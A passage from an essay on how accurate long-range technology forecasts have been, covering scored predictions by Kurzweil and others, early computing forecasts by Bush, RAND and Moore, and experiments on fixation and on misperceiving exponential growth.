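Luu contrasts the futurists with people who knew their field well. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about software in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9. The score depends heavily on the grading standard. Luu says Yegge would get 7 or 8 if he were given credit for getting the direction right, as futurists often are. Luu also acknowledges that the comparison with the Wikipedia list isn't fair, because he chose Yegge after remembering him as accurate.

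Much of the difference between Karnofsky's and Luu's conclusions comes from choices like these. Arb scored novelists' nonfiction, much of it about rockets and satellites, and some of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would be unexciting. Luu scored people who became known for predicting sweeping change, and he held them to what they had written. Forecast horizon can't explain the difference, because the predictions Arb scored did far better even though they looked at least thirty years ahead and many of those Luu scored looked only ten or twenty.

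Karnofsky and Luu also judge success differently. Karnofsky is satisfied if forecasters often get non-obvious things right, even if they were overconfident, while Luu wants to know whose predictions he should rely on. A forecaster whose bold claims are right a third of the time might satisfy Karnofsky but be useless to Luu.

A high score can also come from choosing easy questions. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people who made rash claims. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and won by one month. Caplan needs good judgment about which claims are wild, but Luu says that someone using his method can never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

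### Kurzweil's scores

Ray Kurzweil's record shows how far grading and selection can move a result.

| Grader | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, as repeated by Peter Diamandis | 147 predictions since the 1990s | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| A 2013 project that Karnofsky cites | Made in 1999 about 2009 | About as many true as false |
| A 2020 follow-up that Karnofsky cites | Made in 1999 about 2019 | Almost three false for every true one |
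| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% correct |

The 2013 and 2020 counts include predictions that the graders thought only weakly true or weakly false. Diamandis, an entrepreneur, cited the same Wikipedia list that Luu later graded, though it isn't clear that the list contained exactly those 147 predictions. Even so, no plausible difference in the predictions would explain a gap between 86 and 7 percent. Kurzweil had an interest in a high score, and Luu graded strictly. The two assessments that Karnofsky cites are probably the most informative, because each graded predictions made in the same year about a single later date.

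Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were less accurate than his ten-year ones, which fits the decline that Fye and colleagues found, though his predictions for 2019 may also have been bolder. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine" and considers him too aggressive overall. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal essay based on reading many old predictions, reports a similar impression that futurists are often right about what will be feasible but expect it too soon. Fye and colleagues found that events came earlier than forecast about as often as later, so forecasters in general don't seem to share that bias.

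Luu traces many of Kurzweil's errors to the assumption that nearly everything grows exponentially. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. A person's remaining life expectancy would then stop shrinking as they aged. This forecast applied the forty-year argument to medicine and set a date. Luu found that life expectancy actually rose by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up, and that the trend since 1950 was roughly linear or slowing. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

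### Why these records teach little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reports that he looked for a large study of long-range forecasts that he could learn from and found none. He commissioned Mullins to extend the work of Fye and colleagues, but found the results, reported in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, hard to learn from as well. He concludes only that old forecasts are poor evidence for or against the feasibility of long-range forecasting.

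Vague wording makes many long-range forecasts hard to score. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" was. Another from the same year was that there would be a central data store with wide access. "Wide" could mean thousands, millions or billions of people, and the internet reached each of those levels in a different decade.

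Precise forecasts can be hard to grade too. In 1980 someone forecast a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual number was about 3 percent lower, so a grader has to decide whether that is close enough. Another 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. The researchers who checked it had to guess, because their sources had no figures for that year.

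Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who gave each prediction a 50 percent chance, but a poor one for someone who gave each a 90 percent chance. Muehlhauser therefore had to infer Kahn and Wiener's confidence from remarks about betting odds.

There is also usually no baseline, such as a poll of ordinary educated people at the time or the score of a random guess. Kott and Perconti describe a partial exception, a set of 18 scenarios about mental health care from 1981. The forecasters expected nine to happen and nine not to, and thirty years later 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. So the forecasters probably knew something, but 18 scenarios are too few for a score of 72 percent to be strong evidence of skill.

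Muehlhauser also notes that hardly any of these forecasters expected anyone to check their forecasts, so they had little reason to strive for accuracy. He adds that one method may score better than another because the people who used it chose easier questions, and nobody ran a randomised experiment to find out. Forecasters today can also learn from research on judgment that Kahn and Wiener didn't have, so the old records might understate how well they can do.

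Tetlock and colleagues avoided several of these problems by asking precise questions, collecting probabilities and calculating baselines. Their work is slow to repeat because a new study of 25-year forecasts takes 25 years.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge a different weakness in their study, which they consider far more profound than the others. They counted how many forecasts came true but not how many important technologies the forecasters failed to mention. Suppose eight of a panel's ten forecasts come true, and those eight are among forty major developments in the same period. The panel scores 80 percent, yet it foresaw only a fifth of what happened. Under this scoring, forecasters lose nothing for failing to mention the personal computer. Kott and Perconti point out that for an army, missing an important technology is as serious as a false alarm, because an enemy may have a weapon that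 nobody expected.

### Computing against other fields

None of these hit rates is reliable enough to quote as the accuracy of long-range forecasts. The gap between computing and other fields is more trustworthy, because Albright's judges and Kott and Perconti's assessors each used a single scale for every field, so harsh or generous grading would have affected both sides of the comparison. Fye and colleagues found a similar gap in a separate collection. The gap is probably real, but Kott and Perconti find the reasons for it "far from obvious." Forecasts about information may be easier to fulfil. For example, there are more ways for computers to become widespread than for an aircraft to carry an electromagnetic gun.

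Forecasters did best on computing, which weakens the forty-year argument because it relies on computing as its main example of a future that people couldn't have imagined. In 1967 Kahn and Wiener expected businesses to use computers everywhere. They also expected cheap worldwide communication that might use satellites, lasers and "light pipes," now called optical fibres. They may still have missed a great deal, since Albright didn't count developments they left out. But an informed reader in 1967 would also have had good reason to believe much of what they did say about computers.

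People also rely on the argument most in the fields where forecasts have the worst record. A sceptic in 1967 who doubted every forecast on the list outside computing and communication would have been right at least half the time. Yet someone could have used the argument then to defend the whole list, including human hibernation, because the previous forty years had brought antibiotics, jet aircraft, nuclear power and the electronic computer.

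Even outside computing, a fair share of the forecasts succeeded. Arb's three writers got 25 of their 62 difficult predictions right, or 40 percent, which is much better than people who dismiss every bold forecast assume. But Heinlein got one in 17 right and Clarke got more than half, so the average is a poor starting probability for any particular forecaster.

If Albright is right about the cause, the best sign in 1967 that a forecast would come true was steady, measured improvement in the technology, which had occurred in computers but not in hibernation.

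## What early forecasters of computing saw and missed

The second step of the forty-year argument is that people at the start of the period would have found the outcome incredible. We can check this because some of them wrote down what they expected. Four texts from 1945 to 1978 describe a good deal of what people now do with computers, but they are much less reliable about which machines people would use.

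### Bush's desk

During the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush coordinated the work of about six thousand American scientists. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) complained that researchers could no longer keep up with each other's findings, and proposed a desk called the memex to help them. Its owner would keep a library on microfilm in one end of the desk, type a code to bring up a book on a screen, and permanently link any two pages. Someone curious about Turkish bows could build a trail of these links through histories and physics tables, and copy the trail for a friend years later.

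Bush based the memex on extensions of devices that already existed. Microfilm could shrink a page 20 times in each direction. He assumed a future ratio of 100, which would cut the bulk of printed records 10,000-fold and fit the Encyclopaedia Britannica into a matchbox. By his estimate, someone who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill the memex. Two hundred years at that rate comes to 365 million pages, or about 730 gigabytes at 2,000 characters a page, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Bush was roughly right about how much text a person could keep at home, but wrong to expect it would be stored on microfilm.

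Bush also gave a reason to expect new machines soon. Leibniz and Babbage had designed calculating machines long before, but the parts cost too much to make and broke too often. By 1945, factories were selling radio tubes for thirty cents, and he thought something was bound to come of cheap, reliable parts.

The World Wide Web now does much of what Bush wanted from the memex. But the memex was a desk that couldn't calculate or connect to other desks. He left calculation to large central machines, which would take their data from "a roomful of girls armed with simple keyboard punches." To share a trail, the owner would photograph it and hand over the film. Gaines adds in *The Learning Curves Underlying Convergence* that Bush overlooked conversation as a source of knowledge. On the Internet, people often ask each other questions instead of consulting an encyclopaedia.

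The best evidence for the second step is Bush's description of a camera. He imagined one slightly larger than a walnut, worn on the forehead, that would set its own exposure and take a hundred colour pictures. The only part he found far-fetched was how many pictures people would take with it. People now take more than a trillion photographs a year.

### RAND's experts in 1964

Bush was one man with a good idea of what engineers were working on. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) questioned 82 experts for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers and some of the reasons for dissent, and then answer again. The experts sat on six panels, each of which went through four rounds. They estimated the year by which each development would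 have an even chance of happening, and Gordon and Helmer reported the median year.

The panel on automation expected direct links between shops and banks for checking credit, automatic libraries that would find and copy documents, and newspapers printed by a machine in the home. All of these now exist in some form. It also expected automation to displace a quarter of the workforce by the late 1970s and a machine to score above 150 on an IQ test by 1990. But American clerical employment grew during the 1970s, and computers began to do well on general tests of this kind only in the 2020s.

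The panel's final list of 25 items does not include a personal computer. Gordon and Helmer wrote that a study like theirs "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected" and would mostly narrow down the dates of developments that people could extrapolate from the present.

The forecasters also asked the science panel which inventions the world urgently needed, hoping the answers would point to breakthroughs that no trend would reveal. The list included control of gravity, telepathic communication, and apes bred for low-grade labour. Most of the strange ideas the experts considered were bad, but their willingness to consider them counts against the view that forecasters miss things because they are too timid.

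The procedure may also have removed some good ideas. Of the 49 developments on the science panel's second questionnaire, the experts soon agreed roughly on ten, and Gordon and Helmer chose 17 others to pursue and dropped the remaining 22. An early list for the automation panel appears to have included personal pocket-size computers and a permanent phone number for each individual, but neither made the final list. If the computer entry means what it seems to, somebody thought of the personal computer in 1963 or 1964 and the idea was dropped. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged a related criticism, that reporting medians works against the "far-out predictor" who may turn out to be right.

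### Moore's hedge

A year later, Gordon Moore had a much better basis for forecasting, at least for chips. According to the Computer History Museum, he drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. The Los Angeles Times reports that laboratories could then fit about 60 components on a chip. Rounding that to 64 and doubling it every year for ten years gives 65,536, close to the 65,000 he forecast for 1975. The actual chips of 1975 were within about a factor of two of that forecast.

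In a passage reproduced in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, Gordon Moore expected the growth rate of chip complexity to hold or even rise in the short term. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain," but saw no reason why it should change much for at least ten years.

Moore was more cautious about what people would do with the chips. He predicted home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer," and wrote that the biggest potential lay in large systems. A cartoon printed with his article, evidently meant as a joke, shows a salesman offering "handy home computers" at a department store counter next to the cosmetics.

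Moore's trend line supported a bolder forecast than he made. It implied about 4,000 components on a chip by 1971. That year, Intel began selling its first microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip, with about 2,300 transistors. The processor in the Apple II home computer had about 3,500. Someone in 1965 who trusted Moore's trend line and knew roughly how many transistors a simple processor needs could have predicted that one would fit on a chip within about six years.

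He also found it difficult to predict how far integrated circuits would spread into microwave equipment, but thought they could "completely revolutionize radar" by making phased arrays practical. These antennas steer their beam electronically instead of turning a dish. IEEE AESS, a society of aerospace and electronics engineers, counts the radar prediction among his "very sage predictions," along with the home computer.

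Moore was not a neutral observer. He ran research at Fairchild, which made chips, and the Computer History Museum says that he originally meant the forecast to interest customers in using more complex ones. A forecast like this can help bring about what it predicts. Gordon and Helmer had considered the problem the year before. Suppose that announcing a probability of x for some event changes its real probability to f(x). The forecaster then needs a value x₀ that satisfies

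f(x₀) = x₀

so that the announcement is still correct after people have reacted to it. If f is continuous, there is always at least one such value. When announcements make the event less likely, there is exactly one. When they make it more likely, there can be several, so two forecasters could announce different probabilities and each be right. Chipmakers later planned their work around Moore's trend, so its success is weaker evidence that the future of chips was visible in 1965 than it would be if nobody had read the article.

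### Martin's wired society

In *The Wired Society* (1978), the technology writer James Martin described where he thought the long-distance computer networks of the time would lead. Companies had built separate networks for telephone calls, telegrams and broadcasts. Martin argued that new technology was changing all of them while American law was changing the telephone industry, and he called the combination "explosive." This reasoning has held up well. The United States broke up its telephone monopoly in 1984, and calls, films and computer data now travel over the same networks.

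Gaines thinks Martin came closest to forecasting the "information highway," but some of what Martin predicted would be true of almost any important technology, for example, that some businessmen would make fortunes and some companies would go bankrupt. Gaines was also writing in the mid-1990s, when most people had never been online, so he was partly comparing one forecast with another.

Anyone who accepted Martin's argument in 1978 would still have had trouble choosing the right network. Britain had high hopes for Viewdata, which sent pages of text down a telephone line to a television set. In 1979, two of its promoters compared it to print, radio and television, but it never attracted more than about 90,000 subscribers. The Internet grew out of a research network that linked 23 computers in 1971. By Gaines's figures, it connected 213 computers in August 1981 and more than 16 million in January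 1997.

Even the people who built these systems didn't foresee how others would use them. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau proposed the Web as a way to organise documents at the physics laboratory CERN. They ruled out research into "fancy multimedia facilities such as sound and video."

### Why they expected to share a computer

These writers often had the right activity and the wrong machine.

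| Activity | How the forecaster pictured it | How most people do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Following links between documents | Microfilm in a desk (Bush) | Web pages |
| Getting a newspaper electronically | A machine that prints a copy at home (Gordon and Helmer) | A phone screen |
| Using a computer at home | Perhaps a terminal to a central computer (Moore) | A computer or phone of their own |
| Putting a question to strangers | Terminals on shared computers (Gaines, in 1971) | Forums and social media |

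The last row is Gaines's own forecast from 1971. He suggested that if half the world's population had terminals, a question about Chinese history could go to a historian of China instead of a database. He therefore foresaw the conversation that he later faulted Bush for leaving out, but he pictured it taking place on terminals connected to shared computers.

The pattern has exceptions. The RAND panel expected shops to check credit through a direct electronic link, much as they now do, and Moore listed home computers ahead of terminals.

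Early forecasters also had good reason to expect people to share computers. Under Grosch's law, a rule of thumb at the time, spending twice as much on a computer bought about four times the computing power. The cheapest way to give a hundred people some computing was therefore to buy one large machine and a hundred terminals, until the microprocessor made small computers the better bargain. The forecasters may also have stayed too close to familiar machines, a habit that psychologists call fixation. We can't tell from old documents how much this influenced them, because sound economics would have led them to the same forecast.

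The forecast wasn't completely wrong. In France, the telephone company gave away millions of terminals for its Minitel service, which ran until 2012. Today's phone is a powerful computer, but it relies on distant data centres for searches, maps and much of its storage. Moore's second guess looks better now than it did in 1985, when the personal computer seemed to have proved it wrong.

### Nerve and imagination

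Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two kinds of failure in forecasting. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they lead to. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. For example, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that nobody would ever learn what the stars were made of. About 25 years later, chemists found that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in the spectrum of light.

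The engineer Gordon Bell, who headed research at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) for 23 years, gives an example of each failure from his own field. Denning's *Talking Back to the Machine* includes a talk in which Bell reviews old predictions. In 1972 he correctly predicted that a whole computer would one day fit on a chip, but he also said that chips would improve for only six more years and then level off. He explains that product generations lasted three years and that, as an engineer, he couldn't see past the next two. This was a failure of nerve, because he had the facts.

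Bell's other example is a panel of experts that the US Navy consulted in 1969. Computer memory then consisted of tiny magnetic rings called cores, and manufacturers seemed likely to still be making them at the end of the 1970s. Semiconductor memory replaced them during that decade. Bell says it "appeared from nowhere," which would make this a failure of imagination. But by 1960 engineers had already built the kind of transistor it used. Whether the panel lacked imagination or nerve depends on how much we think its members should have known.

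The missing personal computer fits neither definition well. Moore had imagined it, perhaps along with someone on the RAND panel, and his published trend showed that the parts would become cheap enough. But forecasters had no good reason to think that millions of people would want one. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, considers this the main difficulty in predicting technology. People may ignore a wonderful gadget or use it for something its inventor didn't intend.

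### Expecting too much

Both failures Clarke describes are underestimates, but forecasters often expect too much. Odlyzko grants that people don't live in underwater cities or commute by helicopter. In his more interesting examples, a technology succeeded, but forecasters were wrong to expect it to replace something older.

The number of horses in Britain peaked in 1905, about 75 years after the first intercity railway opened, although both supporters and opponents of the railways had expected them to replace the horse. Trains only went from station to station, so people and goods still needed horses to reach the station. The railways also helped the economy grow, which meant more goods to carry there, and railway companies used horses to move wagons around their yards.

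Odlyzko makes the same argument about travel. For about two centuries, people have predicted that better communications would reduce travel, and each time the two have grown together. Someone who works from home may still drive to meet clients, or move further from the office. The pandemic has since severely tested this argument. Far more Americans worked from home in 2023 than in 2019, yet the total distance Americans drove was about the same. This mostly supports Odlyzko, though the population had grown slightly, so the average person drove a little less.

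Speech recognition shows that people can also expect a technology much too early because it is easy to picture. In 1945 Bush thought all the elements of a typewriter that takes dictation already existed. One machine moved keys in response to speech, and another produced a phonetic record when a stenographer pressed its keys, so he proposed connecting the two. In 1962 the head of RCA's laboratories described a set of machines that would type what someone said, translate it and read the translation aloud. Bell had forecast in 1960 that speech recognition would arrive by 1980. He later called it a 40-year problem that he had mistaken for a 20-year one, and said he was usually too optimistic by about a factor of two.

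Forecasters needed little imagination to predict that computers would take dictation, because secretaries already did. The difficulty was in the engineering, and picturing the finished product gave forecasters little idea of how hard it would be to build.

### Famous mistakes and forgotten ones

Probably the most famous failed forecast in computing is a 1977 remark by Ken Olsen, the president of DEC, that people had no reason to want a computer at home. Bell, who worked for him, says Olsen predicted there would be no market for home computers, while Odlyzko says he doubted the need for them. Olsen later said he had meant a central computer that would run the household, which was a popular idea at the time. None of these accounts gives the remark in its original context, so the remark is a poor basis for judging Olsen.

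Even in its harshest version, the remark is also weak evidence for the forty-year argument, because someone who says that people won't want home computers has already imagined them. By then, Bell had spent about ten years studying how his colleagues at DEC used computers at home, and Apple, Commodore and Tandy all released home computers that same year.

Other often-quoted forecasts may never have been made. Bell repeats the story that Thomas Watson of IBM said in 1943 that there was a world market for "maybe five computers", but nobody has found a record of him saying so. The story may come from 1953, when his son told shareholders that IBM had expected five orders for a new machine from a sales trip but got 18.

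The successes have a similar problem, because people choose them knowing the outcome. Bush is famous largely because the Web came to resemble the memex. If libraries had developed differently, historians might be quoting some other article from 1945. Knowing the outcome also affects how people read him. Gaines calls the memex a "multimedia personal computer," which is a generous description of a desk that stored documents on microfilm.

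In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani tried to be more systematic by collecting 244 predictions about the Internet made between 1993 and 1995, mainly from newspapers, magazines and one influential book. This sample still leaves out everyone who had no chance to publish. Book and Frontani cite research in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts to anticipate whether a technology would succeed, and point out that the students' forecasts don't get published.

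All four texts are counterexamples to the claim that nobody could have imagined today's computing, but we can't learn from them what most people would have found incredible, or how many equally plausible forecasts failed and disappeared. Gordon and Helmer's report is the most useful of the four on this point because it lists bad ideas alongside good ones. Its entries on libraries and credit checks, read alone, would make the experts look remarkably far-sighted, but it also has entries on mind reading and on recruiting soldiers from the enemy population by mass hypnosis.

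## Experiments on imagining what does not yet exist

Psychologists can study fixation on the familiar directly because they control what people see before they start inventing, whereas old forecasts can't show how much fixation on familiar machines held forecasters back. The experiments show that people rely heavily on what they already know, and that telling them to be more imaginative does little to help.

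### Animals from another planet

In *Structured Imagination* (1994), the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to draw an animal that lives on another planet. Nearly all of them drew creatures with matching left and right sides, sense organs such as eyes, and legs or other limbs. If Ward said that the animal had feathers, students were more likely to give it wings and a beak too. Students still drew the same sort of creature when he told them to use their wildest imagination and not to worry about whether anyone would find the animal believable.

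Many students said they had started from a particular Earth animal and changed it, and their drawings were less innovative than the others'. Ward, Patterson and colleagues (2002), in *The role of graded category structure in imaginative thought*, studied where these starting points come from. Some participants listed animals, tools and fruit as they came to mind, while others invented new ones for an imaginary planet. The second group borrowed most often from the examples that come to mind most easily. Ward and colleagues add that other studies found the same habit in science fiction authors and design engineers.

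*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* objects that the task itself makes people think of familiar examples. People asked to draw an animal will think of animals they know, and a student who drew an intelligent cloud of gas might worry about having ignored the instructions. So the drawings are good evidence that people start from what they know, but weaker evidence that they can't depart from it.

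### Copying an example

Ward's result also doesn't show whether thinking of a dog makes people less inventive or less inventive people tend to think of dogs. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) addressed this in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* by showing examples to only some people.

In one experiment, 94 students had twenty minutes to invent as many new toys as they could, and another twenty to invent creatures for a planet like Earth. Before each task, about half the students spent 90 seconds looking at three examples. The example toys all used a ball and electronics and involved a lot of physical activity. The example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail.

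Both groups produced about three toys and three creatures each, but the students who had seen examples reused features from them. They put a ball in 31 percent of their toys, against 11 percent for the other group, and a tail on 37 percent of their creatures, against 15 percent. The differences for electronics and four legs were small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 91 students, a delay of 23 minutes between the examples and the task didn't significantly weaken the effect.

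The students may have thought the experimenters wanted something similar. The third experiment tested this with 80 students in four equal groups, who drew only creatures. The middle column averages the shares of creatures with antennae, a tail and four legs.

| Group | Average for the three features | Creatures with a tail |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 16% | 16% |
| Examples | 25% | 34% |
| Examples, with instructions to be as different as possible | 33% | 53% |
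| Examples, with instructions to make something similar | 44% | 62% |

Students told to be different copied at a rate of 33 percent, compared with 25 percent for those given no special instructions. That gap could easily be chance, so the instruction probably had no effect. Because asking for similar creatures did increase copying, Smith and colleagues conclude that the other students weren't copying on purpose.

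Nobody had told the students which features counted. A student could draw a creature quite unlike the examples, give it a tail because animals have tails, and think they had followed the instruction. Also, most creatures in the ordinary examples group had no tail. The examples made some features more common but didn't stop people from inventing others.

In *How examples may (and may not) constrain creativity*, Marsh et al. (1996) found the same copying in three more experiments. But seeing examples did not lead people to produce fewer or less elaborate designs, so Marsh et al. doubted that copying a few features makes people less creative overall.

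Copying can be a practical problem for engineers. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering students and professional designers to design everyday objects, including a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some first saw a flawed example. Smith and colleagues report that this group was more likely to repeat the example's features, including unsuitable ones. The instructions for the coffee cup banned straws and mouthpieces, but people still copied banned features from the example. They also tended to copy omissions, such as the lack of a way to drain excess liquid from the example measuring cup.

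This result doesn't appear in every group of designers. According to *Design fixation*, a later paper on the psychology behind the effect, Purcell and Gero failed to reproduce it at first, then succeeded with advanced mechanical engineering students. So training in a field doesn't reliably protect people from fixation, and may even give them more to fixate on.

### The nine-dot puzzle

The best-known puzzle about thinking outside the box uses nine dots arranged in a square. Readers can try it by copying these nine numbers onto paper and treating each one as a dot.

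```
1     2     3

4     5     6

7     8     9
```

Connect all nine with four straight lines, without lifting the pen or retracing a line. The next paragraph gives the solution.

The first line starts at 1, runs through 2 and 3, and continues for the width of one more gap. The second runs diagonally down through 6 and 8 to a point directly below 7. The third goes straight up through 7 and 4 to 1, and the fourth runs diagonally down through 5 to 9. The first two turns are outside the square.

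Usually fewer than 5 percent of people solve the nine-dot puzzle within ten minutes. The traditional explanation, from the psychologist Norman Maier in 1930, is that people see the dots as a square and don't want to draw outside it. If that were the only difficulty, telling people they may draw outside the square should make the puzzle easy.

Burnham and Davis (1969), in *The nine-dot problem*, tested a dozen versions of the puzzle and found that telling people they could go outside the square was only "marginally effective." In 1981, Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba waited until people had failed several times, then told them they had to go outside the square. People did so, but only about a fifth found the solution. They did much better when the experimenters also drew part of it for them. Weisberg and Alba concluded that fixation on the square was not the main obstacle, and that people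 lacked experience with this kind of puzzle.

In Burnham and Davis's experiment, adding two dots outside the square made the nine-dot puzzle much easier. The dots marked the solution's two outside corners, so people no longer had to turn their line in empty space. *Training for Insight* (Kershaw and Ohlsson, 2001) treated these turns as the likely main cause of the difficulty. People who had practised them on other puzzles solved an easier variant of the nine-dot puzzle 19 times out of 30, compared with 11 out of 30 for people without the practice.

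The same practice helped much less on the original puzzle. In *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne gave 80 people practice in turning between dots, and 12 of them solved it, compared with one of another 80 who practised turning only on dots. In a second experiment, they taught 60 people to draw or recognise the shape of the solution without telling them what it was for. Seven solved the puzzle, compared with one of the 60 who had learned an irrelevant shape.

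Each kind of training removed only one difficulty, so in a third experiment Kershaw and colleagues combined all the kinds. They showed people the shape, told them it was the one they needed, had them practise turns, and said they would have to draw outside the dots. This raised the success rate on the original puzzle to 40 percent, a large improvement, but 12 of the 30 people still never drew a line outside the square. When the experimenters shifted the top row of dots one place to the right, which breaks up the square, only two of 30 stayed inside.

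Kershaw and Ohlsson (2004) sort the difficulties of the nine-dot puzzle into three kinds. The dots' square arrangement affects how people see them, experience with other dot puzzles leads people to expect lines to turn on dots, and there are too many possible combinations of lines to work through in their heads.

The last of these best explains why telling people they may leave the square helps so little. There are only so many lines to try inside the square, but a line that leaves it can end anywhere, so someone who gives up the false assumption has far more possibilities to search. In *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich tested this on 136 people by printing hints in the dots. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages and odds ratios.

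| Hint | Drew outside the square | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 34 | 4 of 34 |
| Arrows showing the direction of the lines | 10 of 34 | 9 of 34 |
| Arrows that also show where three lines meet | 15 of 34 | 15 of 34 |
| The same arrows and two pale dots outside the square | 28 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

Half of the people who left the square without hints still failed. When people were given arrows, 51 of the 53 who left it succeeded. That high success rate isn't surprising, because the arrows give away much of the solution. But the table shows that people needed help both with leaving the square and with knowing where to go next.

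The advice to "think outside the box" is therefore of little use to forecasters, because it removes a restriction without helping them choose among the enormous number of possible futures.

### Underestimating exponential growth

Kurzweil's explanation that forecasts sound absurd because people think in straight lines has good experimental support. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of numbers or a graph and asked them to continue it by intuition. Suppose a pollution index reads 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index will be about 22,000. Someone who adds the last increase, 93, each year will expect about 600.

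People in the experiment made mistakes nearly this large. Often two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, which in this example means below 2,200. They did worse on series that grew faster. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with things that grow helped them. Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported in 1978 that longer series didn't help either.

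The same mistake grows much larger over forty years. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 32 after ten years. It grew by 16 in the last two of those years, so a forecaster who assumes it will keep adding 16 every two years expects it to reach 272 by year forty. It will actually pass one million, nearly 4,000 times the forecast.

Later experiments had more success in correcting the error. In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans thought coronavirus cases were growing in closer to a straight line than they were. Warning people about the mistake improved their estimates, which doesn't fit well with the 1975 result. The difference could be due to the familiarity of the pandemic figures or to the different warnings. Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele (2020) found that people made smaller errors when they were given the doubling time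 for cases instead of the daily growth rate. Growth of 26 percent a day is the same as doubling every three days, but most people find repeated doubling much easier to work out in their heads.

These tasks have a correct answer only because the experimenters stipulate that growth continues at the same rate. Real growth often slows, as growth in American car production did after 1916, so people who guess low may be allowing for a slowdown. But the experiments with number series gave people no reason to expect one, and ordinary caution would be unlikely to produce guesses that always follow a straight line.

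A forecaster can avoid this error by doing the calculation, as Moore did for chips. The bias therefore explains well why the public disbelieves some forecasts, but it hardly excuses professionals who have the data.

### Remedies for fixation

The most promising remedy for fixation is to describe a problem abstractly before trying to solve it. In 2004, Ward, Merryl Patterson and Cynthia Sifonis returned to the task of inventing animals from another planet. They asked some people to think first about particular Earth animals and others to think about general matters, such as what a living thing needs to survive in its environment. A third group got no special advice. The people who had thought in general terms invented creatures that were more novel than those of either other group.

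An engineer can replace "design a bicycle rack" with "hold a bicycle steady on a moving car," which is less likely to bring existing racks to mind because it doesn't mention a rack. Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing and Perceiving Design Fixation*, tested a similar approach on university teachers of engineering design. One group worked without an example, another saw an example, and a third saw the example along with other ways of representing the problem. Even these specialists copied from the example, but those who also saw the other representations copied less.

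A forecaster could likewise ask how people will find out what others have written, instead of asking what libraries will look like. The first question might have helped someone in 1945 who pictured an electronic library as a desk full of microfilm, but none of these experiments tested the approach on a forecast.

Warnings have a mixed record. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins had people solve a series of water-jar puzzles, all by the same long method. Most of them kept using it on later puzzles that had a simpler solution. Telling people "don't be blind" reduced this by about 55 percent in some groups. Howard, Maier and colleagues gave three of Jansson and Smith's design problems to 12 teams of master's students (*Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, 2013). Teams that first learned about fixation copied less from the examples. The result was statistically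 significant, but it needs repeating because there were so few teams.

Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) eliminated the effect of a flawed example by telling people to avoid its bad features. This may have worked better than telling people to "be different" because it is more specific. But Jansson and Smith's designers used features that their instructions had specifically banned, so specific instructions aren't always enough.

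It may also help to make the obvious ideas explicit. George and Wiley (2020), in *Need Something Different?*, used a task in which people invent new uses for common objects, such as a brick. They say people rely on familiar ideas by default, and they studied whether people can use a list of those ideas as a guide to what to avoid. A team of forecasters could likewise start by writing down what everyone already expects.

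### Unusual ideas and accurate forecasts

Nobody in these experiments made a forty-year forecast. Most participants were students who worked for less than an hour on a task they had never seen. A serious forecaster can take months, consult people in other fields, and return to a problem after reading something unexpected. Fixation might fade under those conditions, or it might get worse as the forecaster becomes attached to an idea.

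The studies of drawing and design also measure how unusual or derivative an idea is, not whether it will come true. Ward's students may even have been right to give their aliens limbs and sense organs, since an animal that moves around has obvious uses for them on any planet. An intelligent cloud of gas is more original but probably a worse guess.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that people will travel to work in 2066 much as they do now, and spreads the other 70 percent over fifty stranger possibilities, an average of 1.4 percent each. The future will then probably be strange, but the familiar picture is still much more likely than a typical strange one. A remedy for fixation would help this forecaster list the fifty alternatives, but it wouldn't help much in choosing among them. RAND's experts had no trouble thinking of strange possibilities, such as apes bred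 for labour.

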